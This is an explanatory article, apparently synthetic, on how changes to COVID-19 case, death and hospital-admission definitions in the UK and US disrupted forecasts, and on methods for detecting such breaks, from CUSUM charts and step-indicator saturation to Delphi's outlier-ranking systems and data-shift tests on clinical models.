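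*Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* (Petropoulos and Makridakis, 2020) reports live forecasts that spanned the change. The one issued on 10 February covered total cases worldwide for the next ten days. It used exponential smoothing, which projects the recent trend and gives the latest days the most weight. On 20 February the forecast was 5,800 cases too high, an error of 7.7%, so the redefinition seems to have done little harm to its accuracy.

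Counting clinically diagnosed patients made the forecast look more accurate. The two error figures imply an outcome of about 75,000 cases and a forecast of about 81,000. By 14 February the total included 15,384 clinically diagnosed patients. Without them, the outcome would have been closer to 60,000 and the forecast about 35% too high. The real effect is probably somewhat smaller, because some of these patients would have tested positive later. But another large overshoot is plausible, because the method had overshot by 388% in its previous ten-day round. The outcomes also stayed inside the 90% prediction interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the upper limit was about 1.2 million cases.

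Roosa and colleagues left out Hubei and forecast cases only in Guangdong and Zhejiang, using data up to 13 February. New cases in Zhejiang had begun to fall around 6 February, but the team still could not tell whether transmission had slowed or the case definition had changed. Their three models forecast between 44 and 354 further cases in Zhejiang over ten days. They recommended the model with the highest forecast and the widest range, because it allowed for another wave.

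*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* gives some reason to doubt that a definition change caused the downturn. The paper compares all seven editions of China's diagnostic criteria and adjusts its model only for the change of 12 February. It describes the other revisions as minor and reports no abrupt changes in the counts around the release dates. That check could still have missed a revision that doctors adopted gradually.

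### Care-home deaths and two versions of one series

For England, the UK government's daily death figure covered only hospital deaths up to 28 April 2020, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The figures for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland already included deaths outside hospital. On 29 April, Public Health England (PHE), then England's public health agency, began counting everyone who had died after a positive test, including people who died in care homes or at home.

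Counting deaths in all settings added 3,811 deaths and brought the UK total to 26,097, according to a PHE statement reproduced in West Bridgford Wire's *Coronavirus update 29 April 765 UK daily deaths in all settings* (2020). The UK total rose by 17%, and England's by 19%, from 19,739 to 23,550. Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, stressed that this was not a "sudden surge", according to PoliticsHome's *Official coronavirus death toll jumps to 26000*. The peak of hospital deaths remained 8 April, Carl Heneghan of Oxford told the Science Media Centre.

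PHE also revised the earlier figures back to the first death, on 2 March, but whether a forecaster benefited depended on where they got the data. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2022) kept a dated log of such data problems on *COVID-19 short-term forecasts*, the web page where they published their predictions. On 29 April they noted that Johns Hopkins University had revised the entire UK series, while the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) had changed only the last value.

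In the Johns Hopkins data, the total rose by 765 that day, or 3%. In the ECDC data, it rose by more than 3,811, or over 17%, because deaths from the previous eight weeks were all assigned to one date. A model that projects recent growth would have made large errors on the ECDC data but very small ones on the Johns Hopkins data. Castle and colleagues, who used the Johns Hopkins series, still warned that their forecasts made up to 29 April were not comparable with later outcomes.

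The ONS published the old and new English series side by side, so a forecaster can measure the gap between them day by day. This change is easy to confuse with one made a day earlier to the hospital figures. From 28 April, according to NHS England's *COVID-19 daily deaths* (2020), those figures also included patients with no positive test whose death certificate named COVID-19. They still covered only hospital deaths, whereas the government's count added deaths in other settings but still required a positive test.

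### New York, and the rest of the Oxford log

Castle and colleagues took their US state figures from the *New York Times*. On 6 May 2020 the newspaper was partway through redefining them and had changed only the latest value for each state. New York's recorded total jumped from 19,645 deaths to 25,956 in a day. Castle and colleagues called the data "currently useless" in their log. Johns Hopkins gave a total of 25,626 for the same day, so the newspaper had probably adopted a similar definition, though the log does not include the new rule.

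The Oxford team switched all its state forecasts to Johns Hopkins data. This gave the team a usable series again, but the new state forecasts were not comparable with the old ones. The national US forecasts already used Johns Hopkins data and needed no change.

Most entries in the log are less dramatic. On 13 May 2020 Castle and colleagues judged Ecuador's data too unreliable to forecast. On 20 May the UK reported a negative number of new cases, which made the forecasts temporarily unreliable. On 4 June Castle and colleagues noted problems with French cases, and Sweden and Iran both passed their earlier peaks in daily cases. Iran's count had risen for four weeks, which looked to them like a second wave. Sweden's whole increase came in two days, after six weeks of a steady weekly pattern.

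Negative counts still appeared two years later. The page's final table, for 16 June 2022, shows −380 deaths for Texas on the last day and −322 for the week. Texas is missing from that day's forecasts, presumably because the program skipped any place with fewer than 25 deaths in the previous week.

The Oxford team had automated the downloading, sorting and forecasting, and by 2021 the system covered about 50 countries, 50 US states and more than 300 English local authorities. When a series was bad, they changed the source, dropped the place or posted a warning. The log contains no case in which they estimated a correction and applied it to the data. This is understandable, since they had hundreds of series to update every other day, but it meant the method had to cope with any problems they missed.

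### Duplicates: a national fall and a local rise

Until July 2020 the UK added together the positive results from two testing systems. Pillar 1 covered hospitals and outbreak locations, and pillar 2 was the national swab-testing programme (Department of Health and Social Care, 2020). Someone who tested positive in both was counted twice. On 2 July Public Health England (PHE) removed duplicates within and between the two pillars.

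The published case total was 313,483 on 1 July. The next day it fell to 283,757, despite 576 new cases. In a notice quoted in YorkMix's *New, more comprehensive coronavirus update shows York close to 900 infections* (2020), PHE gave the difference as 30,302 and attributed it to the new method and a revision of past pillar 1 data. Almost all the removed records came from the pillar 2 column, which shrank by about a quarter. A program that calculates daily cases by subtracting the previous day's total would have recorded −29,726 new cases for 2 July.

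Local figures went the other way. Councils' published totals had included only pillar 1, and on the same day they gained pillar 2 cases for the first time:

| Area | Pillar 1 only | Both pillars | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryedale | 80 | 132 | 65% |
| Scarborough | 314 | 560 | 78% |
| Harrogate | 325 | 694 | 114% |
| Selby | 139 | 311 | 124% |
| North Yorkshire | 1,356 | 2,504 | 85% |

The national total fell by 9% while North Yorkshire's nearly doubled. Adjusting a local series by the national ratio would have moved it in the wrong direction. The local ratios also differ too much for one county-wide factor to work well. North Yorkshire's factor would have put Ryedale at 148 cases instead of 132, and Selby at 257 instead of 311.

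Castle and colleagues began to publish forecasts for English local authorities at this point. They avoided the break by using the series that already included both pillars, but they could not do this for the national series. Castle, Doornik and Hendry argue in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic* that time-series methods like theirs adjust quickly to such revisions, whereas structural models (those built on a theory of how the disease spreads) need someone to adjust the intercept by hand.

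### The 28-day limit on deaths

PHE's death count for England included anyone who had ever tested positive and later died, whatever the cause. The agency chose this rule in April 2020 to avoid underestimating the toll. It worked reasonably well while most deaths followed soon after infection. After the first wave, a large and growing number of people had tested positive, and some of them died of cancer or heart disease but were still counted.

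Suppose, for illustration, that 250,000 people have tested positive and that 5% of them would die of other causes within a year. The old rule would then add about 34 deaths a day to the count even if the virus had disappeared. Like the false positives in a shrinking epidemic, this number does not fall when infections do.

On 12 August 2020 all four UK nations adopted a single rule that counted a death only if it occurred within 28 days of a positive test. Scotland already used this limit. The change removed 5,377 deaths from England's total, according to UKHSA's *Behind the headlines* (2020). The new UK total was 41,329, according to the UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* (2020), so the old rule would have given 46,706. The government had suspended the daily figures during the review, leaving forecasters without new data.

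The new definition reduced death counts very unevenly over the year. Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, report that it cut England's total by 13%, from 42,072 to 36,695, but cut July's deaths by 72%, from 2,086 to 574. A forecaster who scaled July's old figure by the ratio of the two totals would have estimated about 1,820 deaths, more than three times the new count. The new rule changed the latest weeks most, and short-term forecasts depend mostly on those weeks.

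The limit also excluded deaths that the virus caused. PHE's review examined 41,598 deaths up to 3 August and found that a 28-day limit would exclude 4,219. Of these, 2,295 (54%) had COVID-19 on the death certificate. PHE therefore added a second, slower measure, which counts all deaths within 60 days and any later death whose certificate names COVID-19. That measure lowered the English total by only 1,668.

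PHE recalculated the past, so the new series has no jump on 12 August, but the totals forecast earlier in the summer were still about 5,000 too high. Castle and colleagues report that, after the change, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, forecast a different measure of deaths from the one Johns Hopkins published. Two forecasts of "UK deaths" from the same week could therefore refer to different quantities, which makes it harder to judge which was better.

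### In hospital with COVID-19, or because of it

A similar over-count affected hospital figures. Hospitals tested patients on arrival, so someone who came in with a broken leg and tested positive counted as a COVID-19 patient. No agency changed the definition, but what the figures measured changed a great deal as vaccination spread.

Suppose a region's hospitals admit 10,000 people a week for reasons other than COVID-19 while 2% of the population is infected. About 200 of those patients will test positive. If another 600 people are admitted because of COVID-19, the recorded number is 800, and a quarter of those cases are incidental. Now suppose vaccination cuts the risk of severe illness by 80% and infections stay at the same level. Admissions caused by COVID-19 drop to 120 and incidental cases stay at 200. The recorded number drops to 320, a fall of only 60%, and most of the recorded cases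 are now incidental.

From June 2021, hospital trusts in England had to separate patients they were treating mainly "for" COVID-19 from those who were in hospital "with" it, according to NHS England's *COVID-19 Hospital Activity*. The UK's statistics regulator had asked for more detail of this sort. *Mary Gregory to Mark Svenson* gives the regulator's reason, which was to understand both hospital capacity and how many people were in hospital because of COVID-19 illness.

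Patient Safety Learning's *Covid* reports that 23% of patients with COVID-19 had come into hospital for other reasons when trusts first separated them from patients treated mainly for the disease. By 19 April 2022, trusts were treating 8,211 of 13,645 COVID-positive patients (60%) mainly for something else, according to Health Business' *Three in five Covid-19 patients treated for something else*. The share was 74% in London and 69% in eastern England. The 23% appears to refer to admissions and the 60% to everyone in hospital that day, which gives more weight to long stays, so the two are not strictly comparable. The split is also approximate, and trusts supplied it on a "best endeavours" basis, because the main reason for a stay is often unclear until staff have coded the patient's record.

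The health department still regarded the full count as the most important figure, since hospitals have to isolate every infected patient whatever the reason for admission. The full count is the right figure for forecasting how many isolation beds a hospital needs, but it became a poorer guide to severe illness each time the share of infected patients admitted for other reasons rose. A model fitted to the 2020 ratio of admissions to deaths would therefore have predicted too many deaths in 2022, even if treatment had not improved.

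### Home tests and the declining value of case counts

Home testing also made the case series less reliable. People who test positive at home and recover without medical care usually never enter the official count. As rapid home tests became widely available in the United States in 2021 and 2022, the ascertainment rate (the share of infections recorded as cases) fell without any agency changing a rule.

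A team of US forecasters tested whether case counts still helped to forecast hospital admissions, using data from California and Massachusetts between October 2020 and July 2022. Their simplest model predicted admissions from past admissions alone. Others added cases, counted either by the date the state reported them or by the date of the test. For each type of input, the team tried 56 versions of the model on forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021, picked the best one, and tested it on forecasts from June 2021 to May 2022.

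Adding cases brought no consistent gain. Models with cases by report date were about as accurate as models with no cases at all. Models with cases by test date did better in many individual weeks but worse overall, because a few of their errors were enormous. Two forecasts made four weeks ahead show both sides of this. The numbers are daily hospital admissions:

| Forecast | Admissions only | With cases by report date | With cases by test date | Outcome |
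|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, made 12 July 2021 for 9 August | 458 | 319 | 699 | 976 |
| Massachusetts, made 3 January 2022 for 31 January | 441 | 433 | 1,559 | 198 |

In July 2021 the Delta wave was just starting, and cases by test date showed the rise sooner. In January 2022 the Omicron wave was about to peak, and the same model projected another month of steep growth.

Part of the explanation is that cases gave very little warning. Cases by test date ran about three days ahead of admissions in Massachusetts and four in California, while cases by report date moved at almost the same time as admissions. The team lists home testing as one reason the relation between cases and admissions is hard to model, but its effect cannot be separated from the others in this experiment. The team also used the final, corrected data. In real time, the latest test-date figures are incomplete, so they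 would probably have been even less useful.

A change in the publication schedule nearly spoiled the experiment. The weekend zeros described above for Massachusetts began during the test period, and California's series showed the same pattern from April 2022. The months used to choose the models had contained almost no zeros, and models that had done well in those months did much worse in the test period, although nothing about the epidemic explained the change. The team then replaced each run of zeros, and the catch-up figure that followed, with their average, and chose the models again. They acknowledge that this breaks the usual rule against adjusting a method after seeing the test results, but argue that a forecaster working at the time would have noticed the zeros and done much the same. That argument seems fair.

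### Hospital admissions become the target

As case counts became less reliable, US forecasters turned to hospital admissions. The federal government had required hospitals to report COVID-19 admissions since July 2020, and more than 95% typically did so each day. Influenza admissions became compulsory in the same reports on 2 February 2022.

FluSight, the forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013, switched to this series in the 2021–22 season. Until then, teams had predicted the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* gives two reasons for the switch: the pandemic had changed when people went to a doctor, and COVID-19 causes many of the same symptoms as influenza.

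The CDC also changed its definition of influenza-like illness that season. The definition still requires fever with a cough or sore throat, but it no longer excludes patients with a known cause other than influenza, so a patient with these symptoms and a positive COVID-19 test now counts. The size of the resulting step depends on how much COVID-19 is circulating, so no fixed factor converts the old series into the new one. FluSight teams no longer had to predict this series, but anyone who still used it as a predictor had to account for the break.

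The new target's history was short and came partly from voluntary reports. The 2021–22 season had two waves, one from November to January and one from February to June. Compulsory reporting began almost exactly between them, so some of the difference between the waves may come from more hospitals reporting. In that first season 6 of 23 models were more accurate than a simple baseline, and in the next season 12 of 18 were. More training data may have helped, but the teams had also changed, and the 2022–23 epidemic had a single early, sharp peak.

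The federal reporting requirement then expired at the end of April 2024, and for six months hospitals could choose whether to report. A new rule made reporting compulsory again from 1 November 2024. If hospitals with 30% of all admissions stop reporting, a steady 1,000 admissions a week is recorded as 700, and the count jumps by 43% when they resume. Winter respiratory infections usually begin to climb in early November, so a model trained on the raw totals could treat the return of these hospitals as the start of the season. Dividing the total by the number of reporting hospitals would remove much of the effect, provided the hospitals that kept reporting resembled those that stopped.

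The main target of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC now coordinates, is still hospital admissions reported to the National Healthcare Safety Network, the CDC's hospital reporting system. In June 2025 the hub also began accepting forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, and in February 2026 it added these to its public combined forecast, according to the CDC's *Behind the Model*.

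A percentage is less affected by missing hospitals, because their COVID-19 visits and total visits drop out together. But it also changes when the number of visits for other reasons changes. If 100 of 5,000 weekly visits are for COVID-19, the percentage is 2%. If influenza adds 1,250 visits, it falls to 1.6%, although the number of COVID-19 visits is the same.

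## Detecting a change from data versions and forecast errors

A forecaster can learn that a definition has changed from the agency's notice, from differences between two versions of the data, or from forecasts that start to miss in one direction. Notices and file comparisons are worth checking first because they can reveal a change on the day it happens. Statistical checks on forecast errors usually need several days of new data, but they also catch changes nobody announced.

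### Notices and saved files

Data publishers often keep a public list of changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* describes the log that Johns Hopkins University kept of modifications to past values in its COVID-19 data. The university's team moved large backlogs of deaths to earlier dates when it knew the right dates, and left some other anomalies in place. A forecaster needs the log to find out how the team treated a given spike.

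Forecasters cannot follow every notice of a changed definition. According to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*, the Johns Hopkins team was collecting reports from more than 3,500 locations by July 2020 and updating its dashboard every hour. The data can also shift before the announced date, as they did when England widened testing in spring 2020.

The forecaster also subtracts yesterday's file from today's, date by date, which requires saving a copy every day because most websites offer only the latest one. Late records routinely change recent values, so the forecaster has to judge a revision by the age of the value as well as its size. For the insurance-claims signals that Rosenfeld and Tibshirani describe, a 10% revision is ordinary for last week's figure but not for one from three months ago. They recommend keeping even very provisional values, since a long record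 of old versions shows what a normal revision looks like. Agencies often withhold such values. The US National Center for Health Statistics, for example, publishes the share of deaths due to pneumonia, influenza and COVID-19 in a jurisdiction only after it has received records of at least 20% of the expected deaths.

The changes of 2020 left different patterns in the files:

| Difference between two files | Example | What had happened |
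|---|---|---|
| Past values rise, back to the start of the series | UK deaths at Johns Hopkins, 29 April | The new rule now covered the whole history |
| Only the latest value changes, by far more than a normal day's count | UK deaths at the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), 29 April | Eight weeks of extra deaths landed on one date |
| The cumulative total falls | UK cases, 2 July | The agency removed duplicates |
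| A one-day spike disappears and the 58 days before it rise | Probable cases in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, reported on 12 June | Johns Hopkins spread the batch over 15 April to 11 June |

Simpson and colleagues learned of the Massachusetts change from the notes that came with the data. A forecaster without the notes could have found the change by comparing copies of the data from before and after it.

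A falling cumulative total produces a negative daily count, which a one-line program can catch. The check should be run on the raw file, because negative counts may already have been removed from a processed one. *Dataset of COVID-19 outbreak and potential predictive features in the USA* found negative values in some US counties. It set each negative day to zero and subtracted the shortfall from the day before, repeating the step if the result was still negative. One step was always enough in that dataset, but if a series of 1,000 cases a day lost 30,000 duplicates at once, the same rule would produce a month of zeros.

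The last comparison is between regions, because a wave of infections usually reaches them at different times, while a national rule can take effect everywhere on one date. Suppose a forecaster has a 95% prediction interval for each of 50 regions. By chance, about 2.5 outcomes a day should fall outside their intervals, so 30 on one day would be a strong sign of a common cause. Holidays and weather also affect many regions at once, so the forecaster should compare the number of misses with previous holidays as well as ordinary days. The count should include misses in both directions, because one change can lower some totals and raise others, as on 2 July 2020.

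### Outcomes outside the interval, and runs of one sign

A change that leaves no trace in the files may still appear in the forecast errors. In the earlier example, the mean count rises from 1,000 to 1,400 and each day carries over 0.8 of the previous day's departure from the mean. If one-day errors had a standard deviation of 100 under the old definition, a 95% prediction interval extends 196 on either side of the forecast. On the first day of the new definition, the count is 1,400, which is outside the interval of 804 to 1,196. On the second day, the count is again 1,400, but the forecast has risen to 1,320, so the interval of 1,124 to 1,516 includes it.

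After that, the forecasts are still 80 too low on average, but only about one outcome in eight falls outside the interval, compared with one in twenty before. After a one-off outlier, the count instead returns to 1,000 on the second day, which is below the interval, so the forecaster sees two misses in a row in opposite directions.

The check also depends on an interval of the right width. A very wide one, like that of Petropoulos and Makridakis described above, can miss even a large redefinition, while one that is too narrow leads to false alarms. Allévius and Höhle (2018), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, examine a simple rule from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which raises an alarm when a day's count exceeds the mean of the previous seven days by three standard deviations. For a normal distribution with known mean and standard deviation, false alarms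 would occur on 0.13% of days, or about once in two years. But seven values give only rough estimates of both, so the true rate is 1.55%, or about once in 65 days. The rate can be higher still when counts are small. If the seven values are two ones and five twos, four cases are enough for an alarm, which happens by chance on 9.5% of days.

The seven-day baseline also adjusts quickly to a step change. If the count had been exactly 1,000 every day and then rose to 1,400 and stayed there, the second day's baseline would contain one value of 1,400. Its mean would be 1,057 and its standard deviation 151, so the limit would be 1,511. The rule would raise an alarm only on the first day.

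The Farrington algorithm, which many European health agencies use, compares the current week with the same season in previous years. It fits a count regression to those past weeks and raises an alarm when the current count exceeds an upper prediction limit. This suits seasonal diseases, but after the definition widens, the counts from past years are too low for comparison, so the algorithm can keep raising alarms for years unless someone corrects them.

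A run of errors with the same sign can also indicate a change, and checking for one doesn't require an estimate of the standard deviation. The evidence is weak in this example, because after the first day only 79% of the one-day errors are positive, and the chance that the first seven are all positive is about 24%. By comparison, 100 days of unbiased, independent errors have about an even chance of containing a run of seven with the same sign. Seven-day forecasts have larger errors after the change and so produce longer runs, but their runs are also long when nothing has changed. This is because forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday for the following week have six days of surprises in common, so their errors tend to have the same sign.

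### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small errors until the total is too large to be chance. The forecaster first divides each one-day error by its usual standard deviation to get z(t), and then updates a running sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The allowance, k, is subtracted every day so that ordinary noise does not build up. The sum never goes below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, h. A second sum with the sign of z(t) reversed watches for forecasts that are too high. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, which are common settings, the expected errors in the example give these sums:

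| Day | Error after a step change | Sum | Error after a one-off outlier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3.5 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.8 | −320 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 80 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |

The sum passes 5 on day 7 after the step change. After the outlier it falls to zero on the second day. The second sum rises to 2.7 that day, too low for an alarm, and then declines. Noise makes the real delay vary, so a few alarms would come on the first day and some would take more than two weeks.

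The chart also gives an estimated date for the change, the day after the sum was last at zero. Here that is day 1, which is correct, although the alarm comes a week later.

Most of the sum comes from the first day's error of 400. If the level rises gradually, so that every error is 80 from the start, the sum grows by only 0.3 a day and takes 17 days to pass 5. If the step is so small that the lasting error is under 50, half a standard deviation, the allowance exceeds the error and the sum tends to fall back.

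A lower threshold detects a change sooner but gives more false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a sum with these settings gives a false alarm every 930 days on average, and the two sums together give one every 465 days. Lowering the threshold to 4 would move the alarm in the example from day 7 to day 3, but each sum would then give a false alarm about every 336 days on average. The wait for a false alarm varies widely around these averages. In a simulation in the manual for SigmaXL, a spreadsheet add-in, the median wait is 255 periods for a chart whose average is 370.

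Lecture slides titled *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend an allowance of half the lasting shift the forecaster wants to detect. The lasting error in the example is 0.8 standard deviations, so the allowance should be 0.4. This gives an alarm on day 5 but more than doubles the rate of false alarms. Raising the threshold to about 6 restores the old rate and delays the alarm to day 8. The rule assumes that every error has the same average size, but here the first error is five times as large as the rest.

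Forecast errors are rarely independent. Weekly reporting patterns and holidays produce clusters of errors with the same sign, so false alarms are more frequent in practice than these averages imply. The noise also grows with the counts after a change like this one, which makes the detection delay harder to predict.

Whether the chart detects a change also depends on the forecast. If a model repeats yesterday's count, its error is 400 on the first day and averages zero after that, so the sum jumps to about 3.5 and then falls without an alarm. Refitting has a similar effect. After the refit described above, on 100 days from each side of the change, one-day errors averaged only 8, far too small for the chart to detect. A forecaster who uses a fast-adapting or frequently refitted model can keep an older model with fixed coefficients just to run the chart.

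On a related problem in economics, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) point out in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* that standard tests for a break exclude the last 5–15% of the sample. In a 200-day series, they therefore don't check for a break in the last 10 to 30 days. These tests are also designed to be run once. Someone who repeats a 5% test every day will eventually get a false alarm, so repeated testing needs its own critical values.

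Eklund, Kapetanios and Price use a CUSUM chart that adds up one-step regression errors, each calculated with coefficients estimated only from earlier data. The alarm boundary, which they derive by simulation, widens over time to keep the total chance of a false alarm at the chosen level however long the monitoring lasts. The method can monitor for breaks right up to the end of the sample, but they acknowledge that small breaks are hard to find, alarms come late and the cause is hard to identify afterwards. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) warns that when a detector has one fixed threshold, its chance of a false alarm differs from one time step to the next, so two of its alarms may not be equally strong evidence. For example, a CUSUM chart that has just restarted at zero needs an error of more than 5.5 standard deviations to raise an alarm the next day.

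A forecaster with many regions can run one chart for each, but the false alarms add up. With 50 regions and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 39%, if the regions are independent. Allévius and Höhle describe an alternative, Hotelling's T², which combines all the errors into one number:

T² = (y − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

Here y is the list of today's values, μ the list of their usual means, and Σ the table of how they usually vary together. T² is large if many regions depart from normal at once, or if two regions that normally move together move apart. It reacts to falls as well as rises, which is useful for detecting recording changes because a new rule can raise values in some regions and lower them in others. Allévius and Höhle consider this a drawback for detecting outbreaks, which only raise counts. T² uses only one day's data, so it misses small lasting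 shifts unless the forecaster feeds its square root into a CUSUM.

### Searching the whole history for steps

CUSUM charts look forward from today. A forecaster also needs to know whether the past data contain old steps that nobody recorded, because those steps distort the estimated mean. Step-indicator saturation searches for them by letting the model change level at any date. It adds a candidate variable for every date τ, equal to 1 up to τ and 0 afterwards:

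y(t) = β₀ + β₁y(t−1) + Σ φ(τ)S(τ, t) + noise

If φ(τ) is clearly different from zero, the level moved just after τ. The candidates and the other terms together outnumber the observations, so a single regression cannot estimate them all. The simplest solution is to add half of the candidates, keep the significant ones, and do the same with the other half. A final regression includes everything kept from both rounds and drops whatever is no longer significant. In practice, software splits the candidates into more, smaller blocks.

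Testing so many candidates at the usual 5% level would produce many false finds, so forecasters use a much stricter level. With 100 candidates, the expected number of false finds is 5 at the 5% level, 1 at 1% and 0.1 at 0.1%. Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2015), in *Detecting Location Shifts During Model Selection by Step-indicator Saturation*, confirmed in simulations that the rate of false finds matches the chosen level. Their method also kept more of the real shifts than the lasso (which shrinks weak coefficients to zero) or a version with single-date indicators instead of steps.

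In the UK GDP example described earlier, Castle and colleagues used both kinds of indicator at the 0.1% level. With 24 months of data, the expected number of false finds was about 0.05. The search kept seven indicators. Four were steps ending in February, May, July and October 2020, and three marked single months (April, October and December).

The running example would also need both kinds of indicator. The model carries over 0.8 of yesterday's departure from the mean, so only 80 of the 400 jump on the first day is a lasting shift in the intercept, which the step indicator captures. The single-date indicator captures the other 320, which applies to that day alone.

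Unlike the standard tests, the search allows a step at the end of the sample, but there is little evidence there. On the last day of data, a step that starts that day and a one-off outlier are the same variable, so no test can separate them. With 100 days of data before the change and a known ρ, the lasting shift of 80 would be expected to reach significance after about 12 days at the 1% level and about three weeks at the 0.1% level. Even then, noise would keep it below the threshold about half the time.

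The CUSUM chart is faster because the first day's jump counts towards the alarm. Step-indicator saturation is more useful for cleaning a long training history. A forecaster can run it on two years of data and then check each date it finds against the agency's notices and saved files.

### Screening thousands of health series

These methods are practical for a few dozen series, but there are now far more public health series than that. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which maintains the archive of data versions described earlier, has built a succession of systems for checking them. *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (Joshi, Mazaitis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for such checks with Nevada, where recorded cases jumped in March and July 2022 while the underlying trend was falling. The forecasts that 30 teams sent to the CDC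 show similar spikes.

The program FlaSH ranks the newest value of each series by how far it is from a prediction. It first removes negative counts, extreme spikes and the usual weekly pattern, which would distort the model. It then predicts today's count from the previous seven days with a simple autoregression, and compares the actual count with a binomial distribution in which each person in the region has the same chance of becoming a case. If 50 cases were expected in a county of 100,000 and 70 appear, the count is almost three standard deviations above the prediction.

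Real counts vary more than a binomial distribution allows, so FlaSH compares the result with past results for all counties in the same state and ranks the most unusual values first. It also looks for past level changes across a state's counties together, because states generally set the reporting rules.

Joshi and colleagues tested FlaSH with 13 members of Delphi, who judged points from five COVID-19 series between February and May 2022. They saw only points that FlaSH or one of eight other methods had ranked near the top. Even so, only 25 of the 89 points seemed worth investigating to a majority of the experts. Some experts marked fewer than two points per series on average, and others marked more than six.

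FlaSH gave an average rank of 1.3 to points that most experts thought worth investigating but many said they would probably have missed without help. A standard autoregression gave these points an average rank of 8, and the best deep-learning method gave them 2.3. That deep-learning method had not finished training on all 3,341 series after a day. The experiment could not measure irregularities that every method missed, because the experts never saw them.

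By 2023 Delphi was receiving 3–4 million values a day across 200,000–300,000 series. A CUSUM chart on every series would give more than 400 false alarms a day even if the errors were independent. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods returned 14,000–20,000 values tied for first place. The paper's program, Outshines, reduced this to about 21 by ranking each new value against about 10,000 recent extremes. These are the most extreme scores from each group of neighbouring regions on each of the surrounding 28 days.

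On a test set of 6,383 series, the ranking matched the judgements of 17 experts with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the next best method. In daily use, reviewers checked the top 20–25 values and found events worth investigating 9.1 times as fast as volunteers who had looked through the data by hand. The reviewers timed themselves, so the exact figure is uncertain. A one-week comparison between the top ten values from Outshines and ten random values from the older method's tied list gave a smaller difference of about four times.

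Outshines is good at finding sudden changes, but the gap it measures after a step change shrinks within days. Its score compares each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that fall by about 40% for each day of distance. If only earlier days are available, the gap in the running example is 400 on the first day, then 243, 147 and 89. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the score works poorly for trends longer than a week, so a definition that hospitals adopt gradually over a month might never reach the top of the list. A new rule that affects every region at once can instead fill the list with copies of the same event.

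The current system addresses the second problem by letting reviewers group many flagged values into one larger event. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes its development. Delphi first tried ordinary alerts, based on how far a value was from its recent average. These produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and the reviewers went back to inspecting charts, guided partly by the news. When a list of alerts contained nothing interesting, they could not tell whether the day was quiet or the threshold was badly chosen. A ranking avoids this problem because reviewers start at the top and stop when the values are no longer interesting.

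Over a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the inspection tool and about five times as fast as with a bare ranked list. A session produced up to 49 events, compared with one or two before. The 54-fold gain is relative to the manual inspection tool that reviewers had used after abandoning alerts, although the abstract describes it as a comparison with alerts. Reviewers corrected no entries during the evaluation, which is encouraging, but the accuracy of the entries is uncertain because nobody had a complete list of real problems to check them against.

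Delphi rejected a fully automatic system. Joshi and colleagues say a model could take several days to adapt when a reporting structure changes. But a reviewer who knows about a new policy on recording hospital admissions can immediately recognise the cause of a sudden rise.

### Tests on the data that feed clinical models

In a hospital, a clinical model may take in a hundred measurements for each patient, and the outcome may not be known for weeks. Error charts would be too slow, so researchers compare the incoming data with the data the model learned from. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) tested this approach on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. The model used 91 measurements and administrative details to predict whether a patient would die within two weeks.

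Vallijah Subasri and colleagues, who ran the study, did not compare all 91 inputs directly. They passed each patient's data through a trained model and compared the resulting predictions. This reduces each patient to a few numbers and gives weight to the inputs that matter for the prediction. They then measured the gap between old and new patients with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

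Here x and x′ are two old patients, y and y′ are two new ones, and k measures how similar two patients' predictions are. If the groups come from the same distribution, patients in different groups are about as similar as patients in the same group, and the result is close to zero. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination because it performed best on artificial shifts they had added to the data. To find when a shift began, they repeated the test every day on patients from the latest 14 days.

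The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive version in February 2015, possibly because the new test barely affected the predictions. It did find shifts at another hospital when the numbers of BNP and D-dimer tests changed, one in 2015 and the other in 2018. The detector was also slow to show the pandemic's effect. It found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, and only the daily windows for April 2020 showed one.

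Subasri and colleagues found that a significance level of 0.01 worked best for deciding when to update the model. Their simulated monitoring ran for 550 days, so a daily test at that level would flag five or six days on average even if nothing had changed.

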